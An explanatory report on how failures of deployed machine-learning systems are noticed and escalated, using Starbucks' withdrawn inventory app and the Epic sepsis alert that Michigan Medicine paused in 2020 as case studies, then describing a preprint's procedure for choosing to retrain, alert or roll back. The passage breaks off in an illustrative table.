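# Human escalation and alerting when deployed machine-learning systems fail

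## How deployed models fail and who can notice

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function, fitted to past data by a computer, that produces an answer (a count, a diagnosis, a price, a paragraph of text) for new cases. A deployed model runs inside a larger system of data feeds, software and staff, any part of which can fail. Escalation and alerting are the arrangements for noticing a fault and telling someone who can act on it. Automatic monitoring does part of this, but much of the rest depends on whoever happens to be near the system when it fails.

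In September 2025 Starbucks announced an app, supplied by NomadGo, that counted milk, syrups and other drink ingredients in its North American stores to spot shortages. Cunningham reported for Reuters on 21 May 2026 that the app often miscounted items, confused similar kinds of milk or missed items altogether, and that Starbucks had retired it that week. The company confirmed the change to Fortune, where Rogelberg (2026), in *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment*, quoted a shift supervisor, Carl Addison, as saying the tool "started off not particularly accurate and got less accurate over time". Addison said that when the app counted too much of a product, the store received too little of it. Stores have gone back to manual counts, according to The Next Web's *Starbucks pulls its AI inventory tool nine months in*.

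The evidence that the tool got worse is one employee's recollection, but Starbucks passed on comments from baristas who thought it had improved stock-keeping. The order of events is clearer. People who could look at the shelf saw the errors, Reuters published accounts of them from inside the company in February, and Starbucks withdrew the tool in May.

### Why a failing model can look healthy

Ordinary software tends to fail visibly, for example when a page does not load or a program stops with an error message. A model that has gone wrong usually keeps returning answers of the right form at the usual speed. The stock app could return a plausible number of cartons even when the number was wrong. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and industry sources, describe such faults as silent failures. Common measures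 of software health, such as response time and error rate, can stay normal during these failures.

To find the error, someone has to compare the output with the correct answer, or label, which often comes late. Engineers call this wait *label delay*. A barista can count cartons in a minute, but a bank that scores card payments for fraud may wait weeks until a customer reads a statement and disputes a charge. Sometimes the system's own output prevents the label from ever arriving. If the bank blocks a payment, it may never find out whether the payment was honest. Without labels, monitoring software has to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether today's inputs resemble last month's. This evidence is weak because, as Naveed and colleagues point out, inputs can shift without any loss of accuracy, and a model can go wrong while its inputs look the same.

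*Drift* is a change, after engineers have built a model, in the input data it receives (X) or in how those data relate to the right answer (Y). *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, an earlier review by Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), separates two kinds of drift from faults in the data.

*Data drift* is a change in P(X), the probability of a given input, from what it was in the training data. Suppose developers train a plant identification app on summer photographs, and in January users send it pictures of bare branches. The correct label for an oak is the same in both seasons, but the training data contained few oaks without leaves.

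*Concept drift* is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of each answer given the input. For example, a model that estimates house prices receives the same three-bedroom flats as before, but the town's largest employer has closed and those flats now sell for less.

*Data corruption* changes the recorded data without any change in what the data describes. For example, a courier firm might use a model to price parcels by weight, and a software update might start sending the weight in grams when the model expects kilograms.

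People can notice some causes of failure sooner than others. A program can check inputs as they arrive, so it can flag January's branches or a parcel of 2,000 kilograms within minutes. Concept drift may leave the inputs looking normal and become noticeable only when the correct answers arrive, so label delay does the most damage here. Only two of the 94 sources in the 2026 review monitor concept drift.

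It is harder to say how often models decay. *High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026), a perspective on AI in the diagnosis of disease from tissue, cites an experiment by Vela and colleagues in which performance declined in 91% of 128 model-dataset pairs. It notes that this figure does not estimate the share of pathology tools that will degrade. The figure does not estimate that share for other products either.

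### Six steps and the people who take them

Five parties can influence what happens after a system fails. The *provider* builds the system and can change it. In the coffee shops, this was NomadGo. The *deployer*, Starbucks, puts the system to use. The *operator* works with its output or steps in when it asks for help, as the baristas did. An *affected person* is someone the output is about or acts upon, who may never see the system. The customer who finds no oat milk is mildly affected. A *regulator* is an outside body that can demand reports or order changes to the extent the law allows. One company can be both provider and deployer, as when it builds and runs its own chatbot. A deployer that buys its model, such as a hospital, may be able to stop using it but not repair it.

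Between the first error and a full remedy lie six steps.

| Step | What happens | Who may take it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A person or a program finds a sign that outputs are wrong | Operator, affected person, or the provider's or deployer's monitoring software |
| Alert | The sign reaches someone with responsibility for the system | Monitoring software, operator, affected person |
| Sort by urgency | Someone judges how much harm the fault could do, and how soon | Engineers, or experts in the field such as doctors |
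| Decide | Someone with authority chooses a response | Deployer, provider, sometimes a regulator |
| Act | Someone carries the response out | Provider for changes to the model; deployer or operator for stopping its use |
| Tell those affected | People who received or suffered wrong outputs learn of it | Deployer, provider, regulator |

*Escalation* means passing the problem to a person or body with more authority or knowledge, and it may happen at any stage. The process can fail wherever the person who has the information lacks the power to act on it. Naveed and colleagues divide monitoring differently, into defining what to watch, observing, detecting, notifying, analysing and responding. Their scheme ends with a change to the system and has no separate stage for telling the people affected.

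The field also has not agreed on who should take the first step. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on three workshops and a review of 87 papers. It lists "who monitors?" among the open questions and reports repeated calls from practitioners for guidance on tracking incidents. Legal duties to report settle the question for only some systems.

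The word "alert" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. A *model output alert* is the system's warning about the world, such as that a patient may have a serious infection or a payment may be fraudulent. A *failure alert* is a warning that the system itself may be going wrong. A household smoke alarm gives both, a siren for smoke and a chirp for a low battery, and they require different responses. In a hospital, model output alerts may go to nurses and doctors, while any failure alerts go to engineers, who may work for another company.

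People who receive a model's alerts can see evidence of failure because they find out how many alerts are correct. The share that are correct, called the *positive predictive value*, depends on how common the condition is as well as on the model. For example, suppose a model flags 90% of sick patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. If half the patients are sick, 90% of its alerts are correct. If only 2% are sick, then among 1,000 patients the model flags 18 of the 20 sick ones and 98 of the 980 healthy ones. Only 18 of those 116 alerts, about 16%, are correct, even though the model hasn't changed. Yousef and colleagues therefore warn that predictive values from test sets with an unusually large share of sick patients may not hold in routine practice.

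A low value affects the people who are supposed to notice trouble. *Alert fatigue* is the tendency to ignore alerts when many are false or useless, and it affects engineers with badly set failure alerts as much as nurses. *Automation bias* is the opposite tendency, to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An operator prone to either detects failures poorly, so putting a person beside the system does little to guarantee that failures are noticed.

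### Choosing a response

Whoever decides how to respond has roughly seven options. The deployer can keep the system running unchanged, which is sensible when the alarm was false or the fault trivial. It can watch more closely, for example by having staff check a sample of outputs. Engineers can *recalibrate* the model, adjusting how its scores translate into probabilities or the score at which it raises an alert, without changing anything else. They can *retrain* it on newer data. They can *roll back* to an earlier version of the model or its settings. They can send the work to a fallback, perhaps a simpler model or a person. Or someone can switch the system off. Each option involves extra labour, delay or lost benefit. Some providers try to limit the damage in advance with a *canary release*, giving a new version to a small share of traffic first to see whether it does harm.

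Monitoring tools can automatically start retraining a model that has fallen out of date, but retraining can make matters worse when nobody knows the cause. Suppose the courier firm retrains on records from after the faulty update. The new model fits weights in grams and prices look right again, until an engineer repairs the feed and every weight arrives a thousand times too small for the new model. Retraining can also fit a model to a passing event, so a grocer who retrains on two weeks of heatwave sales may order too much ice cream in October. The bank's blocked payments have no labels, so a model fitted only to the payments that went through is trained on few examples of the frauds the old model stopped, and it may let them pass.

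Whether the other responses work also depends on the cause. A rollback helps if a new version introduced the fault, but it doesn't fix a corrupt data feed, and after concept drift the older version may fit current conditions even less well. Switching the system off is the only response that stops further wrong outputs without a diagnosis, but it also stops whatever good the system was doing.

Yousef and colleagues recommend investigating the root cause before considering retraining. They want laboratories to set warning and stop thresholds in advance, and to suspend a tool temporarily when safety is at risk. They also want every update to have a responsible approver, a version record and a rollback plan. This is expert advice, and they say nobody has formally validated their wider framework for adopting such tools.

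### More help with finding faults than with fixing them

Research and commercial tools help far more with detecting failures than with diagnosing or responding to them. In the 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues found many automatic ways to detect a change and send an alert. People then mostly work out what happened by hand, reading logs and comparing groups of cases. Sources that describe a response mainly offer automatic retraining and "guardrails" that block or mask an unacceptable output before it reaches the user. Engineers usually set up both in advance as fixed routines that run regardless of what caused the fault.

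The most common complaint in the review, reported in 31 sources, was the difficulty of tracing a fault to its origin among interacting components. Few sources offered direct help with this. Thirty reported gaps in organisation and skill, such as unclear responsibility for a monitor, and ten addressed some aspect of them. No source described monitoring that covered a whole system, from incoming data to effects on users. Naveed and colleagues propose a catalogue that would match each diagnosed cause and its severity to a suitable action. Software would at first only recommend the action, then carry it out with a person's approval, and act without approval only after it had proved reliable.

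In their 2025 review of 136 sources, Naveed and colleagues list measures of release and recovery, including average recovery time, retraining frequency and rollback rate. Every one of these measures traces to a single source, while measures of drift and accuracy fill several tables.

Two limitations somewhat weaken the evidence for this imbalance. The reviews are not independent, because the same six people wrote both, joined by a seventh on the second. Both also count published work, and an engineer who rolls back a model with ordinary software-release tools may never write about it as monitoring. It is also uncertain how well the detection methods work. Of the 78 sources in the 2026 review that present a method or tool, 45 give no formal evaluation and only nine report a test in live use. The large number of detectors on the market is therefore poor evidence that deployers learn of failures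 in time.

When automatic detection misses a failure, people have to catch it, and what they can do depends partly on what they know about the system. A customer who finds no oat milk may complain at the counter without knowing that software counted the cartons, and the barista may blame a late delivery. A barista who has just watched the app miss a full shelf can name the tool at fault, so her complaint has a chance of reaching someone who can correct or withdraw it. People may notice a wrong result without knowing that an AI system produced it, but they may need to know this to report it to someone who can fix the model. *Disclosure*, telling people that an AI system produced or influenced what they receive, would then be useful for repair as well as courteous. It might matter less where the deployer traces every complaint back to the system behind the result, and it would achieve little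 where no one handles complaints about the model.

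## The sepsis alert that a Michigan hospital switched off

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but doctors often cannot tell at the time whether a patient has sepsis or another serious illness. Many hospitals therefore use software to identify patients at risk. One of the most common programs in the United States is the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems supplies with its electronic medical records. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital stopped the model's alerts after nurses complained that there were too many.

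### A new score every 15 minutes

Version 1 of the model, which Epic released in 2018, is a penalised logistic regression. It multiplies each piece of information about a patient, such as age, a laboratory result or a drug, by a fixed weight, adds the products and converts the total into a probability. The penalty keeps the weights small during fitting, so that the model relies less on chance patterns. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed the model with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, so the data included no patients with COVID-19.

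The software calculates a new score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes. Karandeep Singh, the doctor and researcher who headed the hospital's AI committee, described the score as the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours (quoted in Piatek, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, an article on the hospital's website). An alert appears when the score reaches a threshold that the hospital chooses. Michigan used 6 for its inpatients, and Singh said many other hospitals used 5 or 6.

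Taken at face value, a score of 6 means a 94% chance that the patient will not develop sepsis in the next six hours. A hospital that picks such a low threshold will miss fewer cases, but its staff will have to deal with many false alarms. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) describes two Houston emergency departments where a warning interrupted doctors and nurses when they opened the chart of a patient whose score had reached 6.

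### Who could change what

As COVID-19 patients arrived, Michigan's nurses reported that sepsis alerts had risen to levels that, in Singh's words, "felt untenable". The hospital paused the alerts between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* that Singh co-wrote, attributes the decision to the hospital's clinical AI governing committee. The letter blames "spurious alerting" caused by changes in the hospital's patient population. It argues that the pandemic had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which is a form of concept drift.

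The nurses were the operators. They could see the alert and the patient, and they could report a mismatch, but the committee decided whether to stop the alerts for the whole hospital. Epic, as the provider, controlled the model itself. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes version 1 as having static coefficients, so its weights stayed the same wherever it ran. Michigan could therefore raise the threshold or turn the alerts off, but it could not change version 1's weights to reflect that a fever in April 2020 was often caused by a virus.

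It helped that the hospital already had a committee to receive the complaint. It set up the Clinical Intelligence Committee in 2018 and was one of the first academic medical centres with a body to govern AI, according to the University of Michigan Medical School's *A crash course in AI*. Under the current rules in Michigan Medicine's *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter*, which may differ from those of 2020, the committee meets monthly and can call extra meetings. To endorse a tool, the voting members present must agree unanimously and must represent at least six of nine departments, one of which is nursing informatics. The committee can also have a new model run in the background for six months before deciding whether staff should see its output.

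The charter covers the approval of new tools in much more detail than the withdrawal of old ones. It has no procedure for switching off a model already in use, and gives no alert rate or error rate that would trigger a review. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that frontline clinicians flag models whose predictions clash with their own judgment, and that the committee confirm it has received each concern and report any action it takes. They list temporary deactivation among the possible responses to a sudden event such as a new disease.

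Patients had no formal part in the decision. The current charter lists the hospital's Office of Patient Experience as a consulting guest without a vote. Finlayson and colleagues do not say whether patients were told that a model was scoring them or that the hospital had stopped its alerts. Only staff could see the alerts, so patients could hardly have complained about false ones.

Finlayson and colleagues write that the committee decided to "decommission" the model, but Michigan was using version 1 for live alerts again before it moved to version 2 in November 2024. Their letter, published before that move, gives no date for a restart.

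### More alerts from fewer patients

The nurses' reports led researchers to count alerts across a much larger group of hospitals. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, collected scores from four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020 and lined up the hospitals by the date of their first COVID-19 case. They applied the same rule everywhere, a threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day, so the counts may differ from the number of pop-ups that staff saw.

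Daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363, between the week that began three weeks before the first case and the week that began three weeks after it. The average daily number of patients in the hospitals fell from 10,159 to 6,634, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations to make room. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

Some of this increase would have happened even if no patient's score had changed. People who come in for planned operations are usually less ill than other inpatients, so sending them home raises the average level of illness among those who remain. If the 3,525 missing patients had produced no alerts and everyone else had carried on as before, there would still have been 953 alerts a day among 6,634 patients, or 14%. Cancellations alone therefore can't explain the rise to 21%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients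 who were sicker than before, or who had an illness that the model flagged as sepsis.

Wong and colleagues' data show that the nurses were right about the number of alerts. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were correct, however, so the data don't show whether Finlayson and colleagues were right to call them spurious. COVID-19 can damage organs, and in the first wave of 2020 more than a quarter of patients in hospital with the disease needed intensive care or died, so some of the extra alerts may have pointed to patients in real danger. Even so, Wong and colleagues note that hospitals had designed many of their responses to alerts around bacterial sepsis, which might not suit patients with a virus, and that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short.

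Alert fatigue therefore comes partly from workload. Ward staff have limited time for alerts, and every alert takes some of it, whether it is right or wrong. Singh told Piatek that the study had not quantified alert fatigue, and the evidence for it at Michigan comes from what the nurses said. Their accounts were enough to justify a pause if the nurses could no longer respond properly to the alerts, but they can't show how many useful warnings the hospital lost.

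### Could a control chart have warned the committee?

Wong and colleagues suggest that hospital AI committees may have a role in monitoring changes in alerting patterns. A *control chart* is a simple way to do this. Engineers take weekly figures from a period when a process was running normally, calculate their average, and draw a limit well above it, commonly at three standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how far the weekly figures typically lie from their average. Engineers then investigate any week above the limit.

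The study's weekly table has the figures needed for such a chart, though the study does not include one. The limits below were calculated for this report, with the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case as the normal period. Those weeks averaged 920.6 alerts a day, with a standard deviation of 42.2, so the limit is 920.6 + 3 × 42.2, or about 1,047 alerts a day. For alerts per 100 patients, the average is 9.03 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the limit is about 10.3.

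| Week beginning | Patients a day | Alerts a day | Alerts per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight weeks before | 10,194 | 921 | 9.0 |
| **Limit** | | **1,047** | **10.3** |
| Day 0 (first case) | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4 |
| Day 7 | 8,593 | 911 | **10.6** |
| Day 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | **15.2** |
| Day 21 | 6,634 | **1,363** | **20.5** |
| Day 28 | 6,475 | **1,478** | **22.8** |

Alerts per patient cross their limit in the week of day 7, and the raw number of alerts crosses its limit in the week of day 21. A weekly average isn't complete until the week ends, so the first crossing would have been visible on about day 14 and the second on about day 28. Michigan paused its alerts between days 21 and 28 after its own first COVID-19 admission, when nurses had complained. A committee tracking alerts per patient might have had one or two weeks' notice before the pause, but the raw number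 alone would have shown the problem too late.

In the week of day 7, the hospitals had slightly fewer alerts than usual, 911 a day compared with 921. The chart would have signalled a change in the patients before nurses received any extra alerts. That would have given the committee a reason to investigate the model, but not yet a reason to turn it off.

The example makes the task look easier than it was. Dividing by the number of patients is an obvious choice once you know that hospitals were about to empty, but a committee setting up its chart in 2019 might well have counted only alerts. The timing of the later warning also depends on how the standard deviation is calculated. Statisticians usually divide by one less than the number of observations in the sample, which here is seven. Dividing by eight instead lowers the limit for the number of alerts to about 1,039, which the 1,042 alerts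 of day 14 already exceed. The chart of alerts per patient crosses its limit in the week of day 7 with either method.

The table also pools 24 hospitals, which smooths out variation at each one. An average hospital in the study had about 425 patients and 38 alerts a day. If each patient had an independent 9% chance of an alert each day, three standard deviations above the hospital's average weekly rate would be about 10.6 alerts per 100 patients. The pooled figure for the week of day 7 was at about that level, so a hospital working alone might have had no warning until a week later, about when Michigan's nurses got the alerts switched off. Real alerts would vary more, because a patient who triggers an alert on Monday is likely to trigger another on Tuesday. Wong and colleagues also found that the change in alert rates differed more between small hospitals than between large ones, so some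 would have had little warning.

### How many alerts are right

A chart of alerts cannot show how many of them are correct. To calculate that share, called the *positive predictive value*, someone has to find out which patients had sepsis. Three numbers determine this value: *sensitivity*, the share of patients with sepsis whom the model flags; *specificity*, the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag; and *prevalence*, the share of all patients who have sepsis.

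PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The positive predictive value is the number of correct alerts per patient divided by the total number of alerts per patient. In spring 2020 the 24 hospitals could see that total alerts per patient had more than doubled. The positive predictive value would have held steady if correct alerts per patient had grown by the same factor and fallen if they had grown by less, but nobody could tell from the alert count which had happened.

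Michigan's later figures can be used to check the formula. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 of the model at the University of Michigan and three other health systems. At Michigan they set the threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 0.60. The specificity was 0.83, and 4.1% of the encounters in the analysis involved sepsis.

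PPV = (0.60 × 0.041) ÷ (0.60 × 0.041 + 0.17 × 0.959) = 0.0246 ÷ 0.1876 ≈ 0.13

This agrees with their reported value of 0.13. In 1,000 such encounters the model would flag about 25 patients with sepsis and 163 without it, and would miss 16 with it. The sepsis rate of 4.1% is lower than the 5.9% among Michigan patients before exclusions. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on version 2 in a patient's first hour until standard blood count results are available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before the model could give a reliable score. At Michigan that removed 30% of the sepsis cases. The sensitivity of 60% therefore applies only to patients who developed sepsis after the model could give a reliable score.

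Alerts were right far less often with a separate sepsis model that Epic supplies for children. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* describes a test of it on 166,943 emergency visits, 189 of which involved sepsis. The model missed 64% of those cases, and only 3% of its alerts were right. From these figures, it must have wrongly flagged little more than 1% of the visits without sepsis, but those visits still accounted for nearly all the alerts.

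### Version 1 was weak before the pandemic

The explanation that drift had spoiled a working model became harder to accept in June 2021, when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported a test of version 1 on Michigan's own patients. The data covered 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, so COVID-19 could not have affected the result. At a threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Singh told Malcom, in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, that a patient with an alert had a 12% chance of sepsis during the rest of the stay. Staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

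The Michigan researchers also measured the *area under the curve*, or AUC, which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

Most of the gap comes from what each side counted as a successful prediction. Singh told Malcom that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. His group used clinical criteria closer to official definitions and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had acted. He said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was of little use to hospitals or patients.

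In a statement to Healthcare IT News for *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic called the researchers' threshold hypothetical and said a higher one would suit doctors and nurses on the wards because it would produce fewer false alarms. A higher threshold would indeed reduce false alarms, but it would also miss more than the 67% of cases the model was already missing. Michigan used a threshold of 6 in practice, which Ostermayer and colleagues describe as the one Epic recommended. Changing the threshold could not have improved the AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

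Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) later raised a more basic doubt. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, they tested how well such models work before doctors begin to act. With only data from before patients with sepsis had received treatment or tests, version 1 did no better than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Version 1 counted antibiotics among its inputs, so a doctor who ordered them could raise the score and trigger an alert for sepsis she already suspected.

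The Houston results fit this explanation. In 2023 Ostermayer and colleagues followed 145,885 emergency visits and found that half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun. The median warning time was zero minutes. Only 7.6% of alerts were followed by sepsis within six hours, although 31.4% were for patients who had sepsis at some point in their stay. Both figures are positive predictive values for the same alerts, calculated over different time windows, so a hospital needs to know which window was used.

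In the 2018–2019 data, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* identifies 183 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and who had not received timely antibiotics. These patients, about four a week, were the most likely to benefit from an alert, but roughly 153 hospital stays a week had one. If the rates were similar in spring 2020, a few patients each week lost a chance of earlier treatment during Michigan's pause, while nurses avoided a far larger number of interruptions. An alert would not always have changed the treatment, and nobody has published a comparison of patients' outcomes before and after the pause.

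The hospital acted on the nurses' complaints within weeks, but the study measuring the alert's accuracy came out 14 months after the pause. The committee may have known some of the results earlier. Other hospitals had to wait for publication, and some still used the alert afterwards. Harris Health, which runs the two Houston departments, switched on version 1 in December 2022, a year and a half after the Michigan study and a month after Epic released its successor.

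### A better model that many hospitals have not adopted

Only Epic could rebuild the model, and it did so after the criticism. Version 2, released in November 2022, combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can tune it to their own past patients. Epic also trained the new version on a different definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, an international standard that requires signs of organ damage together with a suspected infection. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes a company statement saying that this definition did not exist when Epic developed its first model.

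The 2026 validation by Wong and colleagues is the largest test of version 2 so far, with 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Each site ran the old model silently alongside the new one. Version 2 performed better at every site and every threshold. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland, while version 1 ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Version 2's AUC was still at least 0.80 on scores from before clinicians had shown they suspected sepsis by ordering antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test.

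Most of the alerts were still wrong. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% for version 1. A hospital that wanted to catch sepsis in the next 12 hours would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case. At Michigan, 13% of alerts were correct, about the same as the 12% that Singh gave for version 1 in 2018–2019, although the two studies defined sepsis differently and the new model caught many more cases.

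Results from one hospital are a poor guide to results at another. The score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which version 1 did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, possibly because sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test version 2 on its own patients.

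Many hospitals have yet to install version 2. In August 2025, nearly three years after its release, Epic told the researchers that 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it for live alerts, and that more than 100 organisations still used version 1. Each hospital decided when to switch. After a review of 22 studies found an average AUC of 0.65 for the Epic Sepsis Model, a spokesperson told TechTarget, in *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that most of those studies had tested first-generation models. That is a reasonable defence of version 2, but the review's findings still matter for hospitals that run version 1.

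### Muting repeat alerts

A model that produces a new score every 15 minutes can flag the same patient many times in one shift. Wong and colleagues (2026) recommend that hospitals silence repeat alerts. They simulated a rule that suppresses further alerts for eight hours after the first, and found that it greatly reduced the number of alerts. They acknowledge that silencing can't make the remaining alerts more accurate, and suggest that hospitals also use team discussions or checks by a bedside nurse to sort real cases from false alarms.

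A study from Boston suggests that muting alerts can do harm. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested version 2 on 31,951 hospital stays in the Tufts Medicine system and reported the results in a June 2026 preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They first used the standard method, which takes each patient's highest score, and found an AUC of 0.86. When they checked hour by hour whether a high score was followed by sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every correct one. When they muted alerts for eight hours after each warning, the AUC fell to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from chance.

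Tuttle and colleagues think that muting alerts after an early false alarm blocks later, more useful warnings. If a patient's score first crosses the threshold at 2 p.m. and sepsis begins at 11 p.m., the 2 p.m. alert counts as false because sepsis is still nine hours away. Muting then blocks every alert until 10 p.m., so the hospital loses most of the period in which a warning would have counted as correct. Patients who develop sepsis often have such early alarms, so muting does more harm than removing alerts at random would.

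Wong and colleagues measured how many alerts muting removes, while Tuttle and colleagues measured how well the remaining ones separate patients who will soon have sepsis from the rest, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. The Boston hospitals also used the general version of the model, without tuning it to their own patients. In the four-site study, where every hospital had tuned the model, an hour-by-hour test gave AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours. Tuttle and colleagues expect tuning to improve their results too, but they did not test whether it would protect against the effect of muting.

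The study's statistic may exaggerate the harm to patients. A nurse who sees the alert at 2 p.m. may watch the patient more closely all afternoon without needing a second alert at 6 p.m. But if she has already dismissed six false alarms that day, she may do nothing, and then the muted alert at 6 p.m. could have mattered. The Boston model ran without showing alerts to staff, so the study could not observe how nurses respond to them. A hospital that wants to mute alerts can at least test the muting rule on its own past records first, and count how many patients developed sepsis while alerts would have been muted.

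## An experiment on when to retrain, alert a person or roll back

Michigan's hospital had few options when its sepsis alerts multiplied, because only Epic could change the model. An organisation that controls its own model can also retrain it or restore an earlier version, so it must decide which response suits the evidence. Most research on drift considers only whether to retrain. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that chooses whether to continue, retrain, alert a person or roll back. The preprint compares this procedure with simpler policies on 13 data streams.

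### Three conditions for retraining

In the main experiments a model makes predictions one at a time, and the correct answer to each arrives 800 predictions later. The software retrains the model only when three conditions hold together:

1. A drift detector has raised a flag. The detector compares older and newer stretches of the model's error record and flags a difference too large to put down to chance. It also estimates when the change began.
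2. Enough labels have arrived. The new model trains on up to 2,700 cases from after the change, and at least 70% of them, or 1,890, must have labels.
3. The model has lost accuracy. Its score on the latest 500 labelled cases must be at least five percentage points below its score on 1,000 cases from before the change.

If the detector has raised a flag but one of the other conditions fails, the software issues an alert. It logs the event, keeps the old model running and monitors more closely for a while. It also issues an alert without a flag if accuracy has dropped by a smaller amount or the inputs look slightly abnormal. If the missing labels arrive while the flag is still active, the software checks the conditions again and may retrain.

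Waiting for labels delays retraining. Suppose drift begins at case 9,500 and the detector correctly identifies when it began. The 1,890th label from after the change arrives at case 12,189, so the old model makes nearly 2,700 predictions under the new conditions before retraining can start.

### The canary release

Every retrained model goes through a canary release in two stages, while the software compares it with the old one.

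In the first stage, one case in every five goes to the new model until 300 of those cases have labels. Both models predict the same cases, so the software can compare them directly. In the second stage, the new model handles all cases until another 600 have labels. The old model still makes predictions in the background, but nobody receives them.

The software rolls back to the old model at either stage if the new one is more than three percentage points less accurate. It also rolls back if the new model does worse than always guessing the most common answer, or if the inputs look corrupt. If labels stop arriving, it rolls back after a time limit so that an unchecked model can't stay in use.

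A new model that survives both stages still has to show some evidence of being better. The software looks only at cases where exactly one of the two models was right. If the new model alone was right *a* times and the old model alone was right *b* times, it calculates

z = (a − b) ÷ √(a + b)

and promotes the new model if z is at least 1. For example, a score of 40 to 30 gives 10 ÷ √70, or about 1.2, and the new model stays. A score of 36 to 30 gives about 0.7, and the old model returns. This is a lenient test, since a new model that was no better would pass it about 16% of the time.

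The software treats frequent disagreement between the new model and the old one as a fault only when the new model also keeps giving the same answer while the old model's answers vary. Checking for disagreement alone would need no labels, but it could reject a correct new model, because if drift has reversed the right answers, that model will disagree with the outdated one almost every time.

The two stages take about 3,700 cases, including the wait for labels. A full cycle, which also includes the wait before retraining, lasts about 6,400 cases.

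After a rollback, the software pauses retraining, since it might otherwise train on the same bad data and fail again. If corrupt inputs caused the rollback, the pause lasts until 200 cases in a row look clean or until 5,000 cases have passed. If the new model was simply worse, the pause lasts 1,500 cases. The software can end this second kind of pause early if accuracy collapses, the inputs look clean and enough labels are available.

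### Why corrupted data can look like drift

A detector that monitors errors can't distinguish concept drift from corrupted data, because both make the model wrong more often. Retraining can repair a model after concept drift, but it is the wrong response to corrupted data because the model would learn the fault, as with the courier firm's parcel weights.

The procedure therefore checks the inputs separately for averages far from their usual values, too many blanks, and readings stuck at one number. These checks need no labels, so they work while accuracy measurements are still 800 cases behind. They caught 99.9% of the affected cases when Sadeghian and colleagues replaced values with random ones, but only 0.5% when the researchers changed the units of some values and blanked out others, a subtler corruption designed to get past the checks. Only the canary could stop a model trained on this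 subtly corrupted data.

### What each response costs

Sadeghian and colleagues score each policy by its *net utility*, the number of correct predictions minus the cost of its actions:

U = K − C × (R + 0.05A + 0.2B)

K is the number of correct predictions, and R, A and B are the numbers of retrains, alerts and rollbacks. C is the penalty for one retrain, measured in wrong predictions. If C is 100, the penalty is 5 for an alert and 20 for a rollback.

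In an invented example with 10,000 predictions, policy A retrains often, policy B retrains less often but also uses alerts and a rollback, and a third policy does nothing.

| Policy | Correct | Retrains | Alerts | Rollbacks | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9,000 − 10C |
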